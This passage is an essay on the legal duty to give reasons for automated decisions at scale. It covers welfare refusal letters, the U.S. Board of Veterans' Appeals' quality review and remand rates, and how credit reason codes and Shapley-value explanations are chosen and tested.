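# Giving reasons for automated decisions made by the million

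## What a duty to give reasons is for, and what scale changes

A duty to give reasons is a legal requirement to state the grounds for a decision when it is issued. Government agencies owe it to many of the people whose benefits, licenses or appeals they refuse, and some laws also impose it on private companies, including lenders, health insurers and online platforms. Legislators and judges developed the duty with officials in mind who read a file and then wrote a letter. Software now decides many such cases, millions of them in some programs, and has begun to write the letters as well.

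Sheila Perdue of Indiana, who has a hearing impairment, received food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's welfare agency knew about the impairment. It still automatically booked her for a telephone interview and then refused her benefits for "failure to cooperate," according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief*. The agency's refusal letters contained the person's name, the program, the application date and a toll-free number. The only explanation was a code with a stock phrase, such as code 315, "Failure to cooperate in verifying income." Applicants had to send in as many as 20 to 30 documents, according to the ACLU, the civil-liberties organization whose Indiana branch won the case that followed. One missing document was enough for a refusal, and the letter did not identify it.

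The agency said that its staff contacted people several times, orally and in writing, and that applicants had generally learned earlier in the process what was missing, according to IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper. The Indiana Supreme Court still held the letters inadequate in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The codes in the letters gave only the "ultimate reason" for a refusal, without the facts behind it. Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes something away from a person, required the letters to state the facts of the individual case.

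The court's argument covers several purposes of the duty. People tend to assume that a government agency has calculated correctly, so an error in an unexplained letter often stands. Someone who does not know why they were refused can hardly prepare a defense, and a poor defense leaves a thin record for a later court to review.

The Indiana judges built on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York City residents who had lost, or were about to lose, their welfare payments. The Court required notice "detailing the reasons" and a hearing before payments stopped. One of the plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counseling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. He could dispute that reason with the welfare office, but it is hard to see how he could have done so if its letter had accused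 him only of failing to cooperate.

In *Goldberg*, the Court also used the duty to constrain the official. A decision had to rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and the official was to state reasons and indicate the evidence to show that it did. Lawyers usually add that writing reasons has benefits of its own. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the expectation that judges who must write reasons will deliberate more and follow the law more closely, a claim that experiments can test.

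Giving reasons is also supposed to make decision-makers treat like cases alike. Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995), and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, though something else may outweigh it. So anyone who gives a reason commits themselves, at least presumptively, to deciding the next similar case the same way or explaining the difference. If a welfare office refuses one applicant over a single missing payslip, it is committed in the same way to refusing the next applicant who is missing one, or explaining why that case is different.

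Schauer acknowledges that deciders do not always honor the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce racist covenants in house deeds, reasoning that enforcement turns private discrimination into an act of the state. It then declined to apply that reasoning to other cases it covered, such as those involving wills and trespass claims. Schauer also reports a view, which he calls close to conventional wisdom among lawyers, that judges' opinions make choices look as if earlier cases had compelled them. On that view, an opinion justifies the outcome but is a poor guide to how the judge reached it.

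### Constraint and revelation

If reasons can justify a decision without reporting what produced it, then whether they work is two questions. Reasons *constrain* decisions when having to give them changes which decisions are made, and they *reveal* a decision when a reader can learn from them what produced it. A reason that reveals a decision is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that drove the decision, so changing them would tend to change the outcome.

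Suppose a benefits officer dislikes applicants from one neighborhood and would refuse them all if she could, but she has to write down a ground for each refusal. When she finds no ground in the file, she pays. When a payslip is missing, which she would overlook for anyone else, she refuses and cites the payslip. The duty constrains her, because some people get money she would otherwise have denied them. But she still hides her real reason in the letters, and if an applicant sends in the payslip, she will find something else wrong. Now suppose a program refuses everyone with savings above $2,000 and prints the applicant's savings next to the limit. The printed reason is the real one, but the program would refuse the same people if it printed nothing.

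The first problem has reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In 2018 the U.S. Secretary of Commerce decided to put a citizenship question on the census, and explained that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) showed that he had begun working toward the question about a week into the job. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and saw the task as finding "the best rationale." Staff tried to get a request from two other government offices before the Secretary contacted the Attorney General and the Justice Department made one. The Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. The explanation did not reveal why the Secretary wanted the question, but the duty to give reasons still constrained him to some extent, because he could not go ahead on that explanation.

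Showing this took more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, and the U.S. Supreme Court added that courts rarely review so extensive a record and should do so only rarely. Judges ordinarily ask whether the record supports the explanation an agency gave at the time. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. American courts therefore usually check whether an agency's stated reasons are adequate, and rarely check whether they were its real reasons.

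### Reasons for a case and reasons for a system

The standard judges apply in that ordinary review comes from a dispute about car safety. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Manufacturers had planned to fit nearly all of them with automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency doubted that people would leave the belts attached. An appeals court faulted the agency for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court also found the agency's explanation inadequate. Under that standard, an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made," and a court may not supply a reason the agency did not give.

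*State Farm* concerns the reasons for a general rule, while *Goldberg* and *Perdue* concern the reasons for a decision about one person. The distinction matters a great deal when software makes the decisions, because the reason given to an individual can be specific and true even if nobody has justified the software's design. A better letter could have identified the step Perdue had missed, but it would not have explained why the agency scheduled a telephone interview for someone it knew was hard of hearing. An official's odd reading of a rule affects only the cases she handles, whereas an odd setting in the software affects every case.

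Somebody also has to choose those settings, which is partly a value judgment, such as how many wrong refusals are worth accepting to prevent one wrong payment. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude describe the *State Farm* standard as a demand that agencies show their work. They think courts should scrutinize an agency's use of AI most closely where the statute leaves such value judgments to the agency.

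Legal systems differ over how much of an automated system's design a refused person may see. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026), compares how lawyers in a range of countries would handle two invented refusals. Italian courts have granted affected people access to an algorithm's structure, logic and criteria. The Austrian answer is narrower. The applicant must understand the factors behind the refusal, but may not need the source code to do so. Britain has no absolute duty to give reasons, though fairness may require them.

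The two refusals also show some of the range of software involved. A restaurant owner applies for pandemic aid on a website that applies fixed rules, and gets a page telling her she does not qualify, with no reason and no way to correct the form. (A Dutch case inspired this example. The authority in Amsterdam at first denied that such a rejection was a decision, but a court ruled that it was.) The other applicant wants a license for a newspaper kiosk. An AI program assesses population density, traffic and her personal circumstances and recommends refusal. The local authority follows that recommendation, citing only the public interest.

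An AI decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person. The simplest is a scoring model, a statistical program that learns from past cases to turn facts about a person into a number, which a cutoff then turns into a yes or no. Other systems recommend an outcome to an official or draft the decision for the official to sign. The most independent are agents, programs built on a language model that carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent handling a benefit claim might request bank records, read them, determine that the claimant is over the eligibility limit, stop the payment and send the letter.

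How easily a reason can be recovered depends on the kind of system. With fixed rules, the reason is the rule that excluded the applicant. With a scoring model, someone has to work back from the score to the facts that lowered it. With a language model, the explanation is itself generated output, and Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that staff may be unable to confirm that it reflects how the system reached its answer. They also expect courts to judge a new regulation on its face, without examining how the agency used AI to produce it, unless something else arouses suspicion. According to Conticelli, hardly any of the legal systems compared treats a learned model differently from fixed rules. Treating them alike seems sensible when deciding whether someone has a right to a reason, but less so when deciding whether to believe the reason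 given.

### Ten million decisions

The number of cases limited the duty to give reasons long before computers made decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument; as Schauer notes, nobody expects it to explain each refusal to hear a case. *Goldberg* itself excused welfare offices from writing full opinions before cutting off benefits, partly because some had very heavy caseloads. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought even the reduced procedure too expensive for a system with more than nine million recipients. Some decisions also need little explanation. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, gives the examples of a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light and an online application for a fishing license, though he thinks cases this simple or minor are fairly rare.

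Suppose a hypothetical system makes ten million decisions a year and gives a reason for each. Reading the reasons at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, the work of about 83 full-time employees at 2,000 hours a year. A minute is long enough to notice that a letter is garbled, but comparing it with a file of 20 or 30 documents might take ten minutes, which would require more than 830 readers. If one decision in a hundred is wrong under the program's own rules, 100,000 people a year get a wrong answer, and many of those answers will read perfectly well.

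Writing a reason by hand takes longer than reading one, so offices with this kind of volume fell back on template reasons, fixed texts such as Indiana's codes that are attached to many decisions without regard to the facts of each. In a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ascher and Lewis observe that written accounts of official reasoning are often complicated and slow to produce, and that language models can already write convincing prose quickly, even on technical subjects. A model can write a generated reason, a text about the particular case, for each of the ten million cases at almost no cost, but having a person read them costs as much as before.

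A generated letter can name the missing payslip, cite the rule and give the deadline, which seems to give the Indiana plaintiffs what they asked for. Much of that never needed a language model. The agency only had to record which document it lacked, and IBJ reported that the appeals judges saw "no great burden" in identifying the specific reason.

A letter saying that the March payslip was missing used to be evidence that an official had looked for it. A generated letter can be just as specific without anyone having opened the file, and Pasquale worries that overworked officials will simply sign what the model produces. He argues that the law should require reasons to come from a human mind, and points to the word "articulate" in *State Farm*, which he takes to imply thought. One verb is weak support for that argument. He has a stronger authority in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*,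 where the judges held that a minister with a statutory duty to consider people's submissions had to know what they contained, and could not rely on someone else's summary.

Officials rubber-stamped other people's drafts long before software wrote any, and the law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost. Pasquale also concedes that it may be very hard to tell afterwards whether an official thought about a case. A rule that requires officials to think is hard to enforce if the only evidence is a text that a model could have written.

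The commitment that Schauer describes also weakens, though less obviously. Everyone refused under code 315 gets the same reason, so a lawyer can compare a hundred such refusals and ask why other people with the same papers were paid. Ten million separately worded letters are much harder to compare. Nobody at the agency has read them all, and a model drafting the next letter does not use the earlier ones unless someone has built the system to do so. The agency could search the letters for conflicts with software or have staff check a sample, but it would have to decide to do so.

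## The US Board of Veterans' Appeals and its reviewed sample

The U.S. Board of Veterans' Appeals has had lawyers check a random sample of its draft decisions since 1998. The Board is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and hears appeals from former members of the armed forces, mostly about disability payments. VA's regional offices decide claims first, and veterans who disagree can appeal to the Board. Attorneys there draft the decisions, and administrative judges, called veterans law judges, sign them. The Board decided around 100,000 appeals a year in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By late July 2025 the Board had completed more than 92,000 appeals that fiscal year and was on course for a record, according to Audacy's *Board of Veterans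 Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025).

Most of the evidence about the Board predates language models that could write a legal opinion, so it suggests how a duty to give reasons works at high volume when people do the writing. The judges work under pressure. One told two Stanford and UCLA law professors who studied the Board, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by the two professors, reports that a judge has to decide 25 to 30 cases a week and that a typical case contains thousands of pages. In a 40-hour week, that is roughly an hour and a half per case.

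### "Reasons or bases"

Until 1988 the Board's decisions on veterans' claims were final. Congress then created a specialist court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, and required every Board decision to state the "reasons or bases" for its findings on all material issues of fact and law (38 U.S.C. 7104(d)). Ridgway and Ames (2018) write in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* that the phrase appears nowhere else in the federal code and that the legislative history does not explain it.

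The court partly defined the phrase in *Gilbert v. Derwinski* (1990), one of its earliest cases. The Board had denied a veteran's claim without discussing whether his evidence was credible. The court held that the Board must identify the findings it considers crucial, account for the evidence it finds persuasive or unpersuasive, and explain its decision clearly enough for a court to review.

A more recent case, described by Werner Hoffman, the law firm that represented the veteran, illustrates this. In October 2023 the Board refused the veteran higher ratings for unstable knees for certain earlier periods. In its opinion, the Board did not address his 2016 statement describing persistent instability in his left knee or explain how it assessed a 2018 MRI scan. The court threw out that part of the decision and ordered a remand, which sent the case back for the Board to decide again. The remand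 did not entitle him to a higher rating.

The court rarely decides whether the veteran should have won. It follows *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the source of the rule in *State Farm* that a court may not supply a reason the agency did not give. Once the court finds a gap in the Board's explanation, it can send the case back. Ridgway and Ames think the court misreads *Chenery*. They argue that the rule protects an agency's power to make policy, whereas most veterans' cases depend on facts about one person, and the court has express authority to correct the Board's clear factual errors.

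How much explanation an opinion needs depends a good deal on which judge reviews it. The court has held that the Board need not discuss every favorable piece of evidence, but it has also sent back opinions that cited specific evidence and gave a clear reason, because it wanted more detail. In fiscal year 2016, one of the court's judges sent back 26 percent of the issues they reviewed and another sent back 60 percent. Unless those two judges had very different cases, one could accept an opinion that the other would send back.

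### Drawing drafts at random

Between 2003 and 2016, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its draft opinions for quality review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft. The program's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce remands from the court. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested the program on internal data covering nearly 600,000 cases. They found that it had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

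This result deserves to be taken seriously because cases were chosen for review at random. If supervisors had picked the drafts that looked weak, the reviewed cases would have been worse from the start, which might have hidden a real improvement. Random selection gives the reviewed and unreviewed cases much the same mix of judges, disabilities and lawyers, so any lasting difference between them should come from the review. Ho and colleagues found almost no difference, and they had enough cases to make their estimates precise.

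If the memoranda taught judges to write better opinions in general, the unreviewed cases would have improved along with the reviewed ones, and the comparison could miss that benefit. There isn't much sign that this happened. Ridgway and Ames report that inadequate explanation made up a growing share of the court's grounds for remand from 2008 onward. This is weak evidence, because a share can also grow when other problems become rarer, and one other common ground, VA's failure to help the veteran gather evidence, did become rarer.

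More basically, the program could improve only the drafts it flagged. For over a decade the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent, meaning reviewers found errors in only 5 to 9 percent of drafts. Even if the judges had corrected all of these, more than nine in ten opinions would have gone out unchanged.

The reviewers could have flagged many more defective rationales. SIEPR's article reports that they identified them at one-sixth of the court's rate for the same decisions. A clean review was also a poor guide to whether a decision would survive in court. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court still reversed or sent back about three quarters of them.

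Ho and colleagues conclude that the program probably failed by design. The office that looked for errors also produced the accuracy rate the Board gave Congress and the public. A stricter reviewer would have sent judges more corrections and made the Board look worse. The researchers found that the Board counted errors extremely deferentially, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62 percent more than the year before, and reported 94 percent accuracy.

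David Ames, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that while he ran the quality review office he had come to suspect that its work did veterans no good. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article he wrote with Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the program to placate Congress with an "appearance of accuracy." The lottery shows that the review did not work, but it can't establish the Board's motive. That claim rests on internal documents, interviews and presumably Ames's own experience. The documents give it some support, since VA's general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate as early as 2010 because the court was sending back so many decisions.

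### Ninety-two percent accurate, eighty percent sent back

GAO found much the same gap in 2023, when the Board had a new appeals system, created by a 2017 law, alongside the old one. In fiscal year 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts from the new system, an error rate of 8.1 percent by the Board's standard. GAO applied that rate to all 23,529 decisions the Board made under the new system that year and estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of them may have contained at least one error.

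Some of those errors may never have reached a veteran, because the judges had a chance to correct them first. But judges were free to ignore a reviewer's memorandum, and the Board did not track whether they acted on it.

Over fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the court sent back more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed, wholly or in part. About three quarters of the grounds that the Board recorded for these remands were inadequate reasons or bases. (These records have gaps: the Board did not log the grounds at all in 2020, or for half of 2022.)

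The figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The Board told GAO that veterans leave more than 92 percent of its decisions unappealed. If veterans appeal 8,000 of 100,000 decisions and the court sends back 80 percent of those, then 6,400 come back, or 6.4 percent of the total. Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, so the 80 percent is not an error rate for the whole Board. The 92 percent is also weak evidence that the Board decides well, since it includes decisions that gave veterans what they asked for and decisions that they had no right to appeal yet.

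Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap remained when Ho and colleagues compared how the reviewers and the court treated the same decisions. The two also applied different standards. Board officials told GAO that reviewers respect the judges' discretion and look only for errors that are "undebatable." A majority of the review attorneys and their chief have to agree that something is an error before the judge hears about it. The court, by contrast, can send a case back because it wants a fuller discussion.

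An inadequate explanation could count as an error inside the Board, but it seems it usually had to be glaring. GAO describes three types of error in the Board's standards: mistakes that affect the veteran's experience of dealing with the Board, failures to follow the proper process, and mistakes of fact or law that clearly changed the outcome. None is specifically about poor explanation. Still, one of the most common errors that reviewers recorded under the new system was failing to address an argument for granting the claim, which leaves the opinion without a reason it should contain. This made up 12 percent of errors in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. The largest category, at 31 percent, was sending cases back to the regional offices unnecessarily, which is unrelated to explanation.

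The court faults the Board more often for discussing a point inadequately than for not discussing it at all. The Board's database records the two separately, and in fiscal year 2016 inadequate discussion accounted for more than 64 percent of the grounds related to reasons or bases, and for nearly half of all grounds for remand. Reviewers can easily agree that an opinion never mentions an MRI scan, but whether two sentences about the scan are enough is debatable more or less by definition, so a reviewer looking for undebatable errors will tend to let the discussion pass.

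In the Board's defense, its officials told GAO that the statute does not define "reasons or bases," and that such a subjective term gives the court broad license to send cases back. The court's clerk issues most remands after the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers agree to them, so no judge has ruled on those cases. The court reverses the Board outright in only one or two dozen cases a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

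I would give the complaint about subjectivity some weight, given how much the court's own judges differ.

The point about agreed remands is weaker, because VA's own lawyers have to sign such an agreement, and court officials told GAO that one generally acknowledges a mistake of fact or law, or a need for more information. Reversals are rare mostly because the court usually rules only on the Board's explanation and seldom decides whether the denial was right.

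"Sent back" also includes many decisions that were sent back only in part. *U.S. Court of Appeals for Vet Claims Annual Report Findings*, a law firm's summary of one of the court's yearly reports, gives the outcomes of 8,430 appeals. The court upheld the Board completely in 551 of them. In the largest group, 3,562 appeals, it sent back part of the decision and affirmed or dismissed the rest.

### Whether better reasons change the result

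If having to properly explain a denial constrains the Board, some denials should turn into grants when the court demands a better explanation. Ridgway and Ames report what happened to 225 issues that the court sent back in the first nine weeks of 2011. (An issue is a claim for one benefit, and an appeal often contains several.) The Board immediately granted 15 percent, at least in part, denied 9 percent, and sent the other 76 percent to a regional office to collect more evidence.

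VA eventually granted 92 of the 225 issues, or 41 percent. But 60 of those grants relied on evidence added to the file after the court's ruling. VA granted only 32 issues, 14 percent of the total, on the evidence the Board already had when it denied them.

Ridgway and Ames consider 14 percent low and argue that these remands do little to correct errors. But all these veterans had already lost, and without a remand their denials would have stood. One in seven then won on the same evidence, which is a meaningful number. The Board was not necessarily clearly wrong in each of those cases, and Ridgway and Ames note that some may have been close calls that the remand tipped the other way. Remands were not assigned by lottery, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from having to write better reasons and how much from someone looking at the case again.

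The larger benefit of the duty to give reasons was that it let veterans add evidence to their files. Many veterans first get a lawyer when they go to court, and by then the lawyer has had no chance to shape the evidence. A remand provides that chance, and arguing that the Board explained itself badly is a convenient way to get one, because almost any long file contains something the opinion could have discussed at greater length.

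The rewritten opinion is also doubtful evidence of how the Board reached its original decision. Suppose a judge denied the knee claim without looking at the MRI scan, then read it on remand and explained why it makes no difference. That explanation may be the judge's real reason for the new denial, but it cannot show why the judge first denied the claim.

Across the whole system, the court led the Board to send many more cases back to regional offices, but not to grant a larger share of issues. In the decade before Congress created the court, the Board sent back between 13 and 21 percent of its cases each year. In fiscal year 1992 it sent back 50.5 percent. The share of issues it granted stayed between 12 and 15 percent in every year from 2005 to 2016, excluding decisions that only reopened an old claim. In many cases the Board ordered more evidence to be collected instead of denying the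 claim, and most of those cases later returned to it.

Veterans also waited longer for decisions. The average appeal took 462 days in fiscal year 1991 and 1,698 days in 2016, not counting the time that cases spent back at the regional offices. Ridgway and Ames attribute the increase to the court, and the Board made the same complaint in its reports from the early 1990s. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and appeals have become more complicated, averaging 1.28 issues each around 1960 and 2.8 in 2016. Still, it would be surprising if the court had little to do with the increase.

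### Changes since 2023

One official calculated the Board's accuracy rate, nobody checked the work, and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. The Board hoped that Caseflow, its case-management software, would eventually calculate the rate for the new appeals system. The VA inspector general's audit *VA Can Strengthen Appeals Processing and Tracking by Improving Caseflow Program Management* (2025) found that Caseflow still had problems with reporting and that VA's technology office restricted the Board's direct access to the developers.

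Some of this has improved. Since January 2024, more than one official has worked on the calculation, and by June 2024 the Board required judges to reply in writing to a reviewer's memorandum, saying whether they agreed and whether they were fixing the error. But GAO's status notes, the latest from October 2024, still list all four of its recommendations as open.

The Board rejected outright one of the four proposals, to study how consistently its judges decide, arguing that judges must be independent and that cases differ. GAO replied that it wanted the Board only to find out whether some judges were misreading the law, not to force them to agree. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) was already following up on a 2002 recommendation that VA assess the consistency of its decisions at every level. If giving a reason is supposed to commit a judge to deciding later similar cases the same way,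 a consistency study is an obvious way to check whether it does.

The Board has kept improving by its own measure. Hennings (2026) reports in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that its reviewers found 159 errors in a sample of 3,598 decisions in fiscal year 2024, so at least 95.6 percent of the sample had no recorded errors. Hennings, a former Board judge who now represents veterans, says that the court's remand rate has not changed materially in nearly two decades, though his figure of about 80 percent comes from GAO and covers only fiscal years 2020 to 2022. The Board itself remanded 39 percent of appeals under the new system, wholly or in part, in fiscal year 2025.

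The U.S. House of Representatives' *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Board to report each year why it remands appeals and how often each cause applies. A House committee approved an amended version in May 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. As introduced, the bill would not require the Board to analyze the court's remands. Board officials had told GAO that they had not analyzed the causes of those remands and that reducing them was not a goal. But reducing them had been a stated purpose of the review program that Ho and colleagues studied.

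Another possible reform is for the court to order a "limited remand" when it finds a gap. The court would keep the case while the Board carries out a specific task, so the veteran would not have to start another appeal. The court held in 1995 that it had no power to do this, but has since decided that it sometimes does, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) told Congress. Ridgway and Ames would go further and have the court review the Board's findings of fact directly. Veterans would get an answer sooner, but the work would be demanding for judges. When Ridgway and Ames were writing, most of the judges had little experience deciding veterans' claims, and they no longer received the complete file.

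VA uses AI, mainly on initial claims. One tool fills in parts of draft memos about a veteran's exposure to toxic substances, a job that can take 30 to 60 minutes by hand, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). A VA technology official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board says that AI cannot generate the reasoning that determines the outcome of a case.

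If the American Board ever let a language model draft its opinions, the model could easily mention every statement and scan in a file of several thousand pages. That would probably eliminate many of the omissions that reviewers and the court find easiest to spot. But the court held long ago that listing the evidence is not enough, so its judges would still have to decide whether an opinion discussed each item adequately. They already disagree about that when people write the opinions.

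## Reason codes in consumer credit refusals

A U.S. lender can lawfully explain a credit refusal in three words, such as "length of residence." Lenders call these phrases reason codes and usually use software to select the ones that go in the letter. By contrast, the Board of Veterans' Appeals can lose in court for discussing a veteran's MRI scan too briefly.

The duty behind reason codes is one of the oldest that apply to large-scale automated decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces it to 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses someone credit, or makes certain unfavorable changes to an existing account, must give the "principal reasons." The law's purpose is a good argument for requiring the actual reasons. If any plausible reason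 were enough, a lender that refused people because of their race could cite their income.

Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires specific reasons. A lender can't satisfy it by citing its internal standards or by telling the applicant that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score," a phrase as uninformative as Indiana's "failure to cooperate."

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, gives further details in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If the age of the applicant's car was such a factor, the letter has to include it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor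 counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

Some lenders decide in stages. If a scoring program refuses the applicant, the reasons have to come from the score. If she passes and an employee then refuses her, the reasons have to come from what the employee reviewed. A lender that automatically turns down anyone with a bankruptcy has to cite the bankruptcy.

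The wording of a reason code is fixed, like Indiana's wording, but the software is supposed to choose the code based on the applicant's own figures. Whether the stated reason is faithful depends on how the software makes that choice.

### Points lost, and compared with whom

A scorecard, the simplest kind of scoring model, awards points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. For example, if a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 180, the lender refuses an applicant who scores 145.

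| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 65 | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Share of card limits in use | 35 | 80 | 55 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| Recent credit applications | 20 | 50 | 45 | 44 |
| Total | 145 | 300 | 215 | 182 |

Suppose a lender prints two reasons for refusing an applicant. It can correctly calculate three different pairs, depending on what it compares her points with. Measured against the maximum, she lost the most points on length of credit history (55) and card use (45). Compared with the average applicant, she is furthest behind on recent applications (25) and card use (20). Compared with people who just pass, she is furthest behind on recent applications (24) and length of credit history (13).

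The commentary expressly accepts both averages, and any other method that produces substantially similar results. Measuring points lost against the maximum would be hard to defend here, because it ranks length of history first, when comparison with the average applicant ranks it only third. Few people have the longest possible credit history, so nearly everyone loses points for it under that method. But the two approved methods also give different second reasons for her refusal. Her late payments count against her in the comparison with the average applicant, but not in the comparison with people who just pass, because she has 5 points more than they do on that item.

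A lender can compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants, which shows what is unusual about her, or with the average of those who just pass, which shows what separates her from people who got the loan. Both comparisons are reasonable, but she can't tell from the letter which one the lender used.

### Shapley values

A scorecard adds up points, so a given factor lowers an applicant's score by the same amount whatever else is in her file. In a machine-learned model, the factors can interact. A high card balance might barely affect the score of someone who has never paid late but greatly lower the score of someone who has.

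Suppose a model puts an approved applicant's chance of default at 4 percent and a refused applicant's at 18 percent, and the two differ only in card use and late payments. If the approved applicant had the refused applicant's card use, her predicted risk would be 6 percent. If she had only the refused applicant's late payments, it would be 8 percent. With both, it would be 18 percent. Card use therefore adds 2 percentage points if it changes first and 10 if it changes second, while late payments add 4 points if they change first and 12 if they change second.

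The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it was designed to divide a team's output fairly among its members. Here it averages each input's effect on the predicted risk over every order in which the inputs could change. Card use gets 6 points, the average of 2 and 10, and late payments get 8, the average of 12 and 4, so the lender would list late payments first. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to exactly f(x) − f(r), where f(x) is the applicant's predicted risk and f(r) is that of the person she is compared with.

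*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this exact total shows only that the values account for the comparison the lender chose, not that the division is correct. The lender may still have compared her with an unsuitable person, so the scorecard's problem remains.

Lenders also have to decide how to group the inputs, because a model may use several that measure nearly the same thing. Upstart, which uses AI for lending, describes its method in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. Upstart calculates a value for each input with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, combines the values into predefined groups of similar inputs and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant. It also works out a direction, so that it can tell applicants in the letter that their balances were high, which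 is more than Regulation B requires.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows that combining the values of separate inputs does not generally give the same answer as calculating one value for the whole group. Grouping can also hide useful detail. If the group that counted most against an applicant is credit cards, the problem may be a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit. The Shapley formula doesn't specify which person to use for comparison or how to group the inputs, so two lenders can apply it correctly and print different reasons.

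Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem. The calculation changes some inputs while leaving others alone, and with credit data this often produces combinations that no real person could have. For example, it may have the model score someone whose highest card use over the past year is lower than their average card use over the same year.

One way around this is to estimate the unchanged inputs from the known ones, so that the model scores only realistic people, but this can change which inputs are blamed. Suppose card balance and card use always move together in a lender's data, and the model takes in both but relies only on the balance. Changing one input at a time puts all the blame on the balance. The estimating method splits the blame equally, because the balance can be worked out from the card use. It therefore blames an input that had no effect on the score, which is a problem under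 a rule that allows only factors actually scored.

Changing one input at a time seems closer to what Regulation B requires, but it also has the odd consequence that a second model that relied only on card use would make the same decision about every real applicant, but its letters would contain a different reason.

### Testing the explanation tools

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well such tools work on credit models. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, conducted the study together, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and others. They trained several models on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression, which is closely related to the scorecard, and the most complex used hundreds of inputs. They then randomly selected 3,000 applicants whose chance of default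 was above 10 percent according to one of the complex models, and treated them as refused.

Five companies and the researchers supplied nine sets of explanations. For each refused applicant, a tool had to pick the four inputs that drove the decision. The models were too complex for anyone to know the right four, so the researchers tested the picks indirectly.

They first looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four chosen inputs. If the model would approve that person, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In a separate test, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether the model would now approve her. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs.

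| Method, on complex models | Similar applicants approved | Refusals overturned by changing the four inputs | Inputs shared by two tools, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | not tested |

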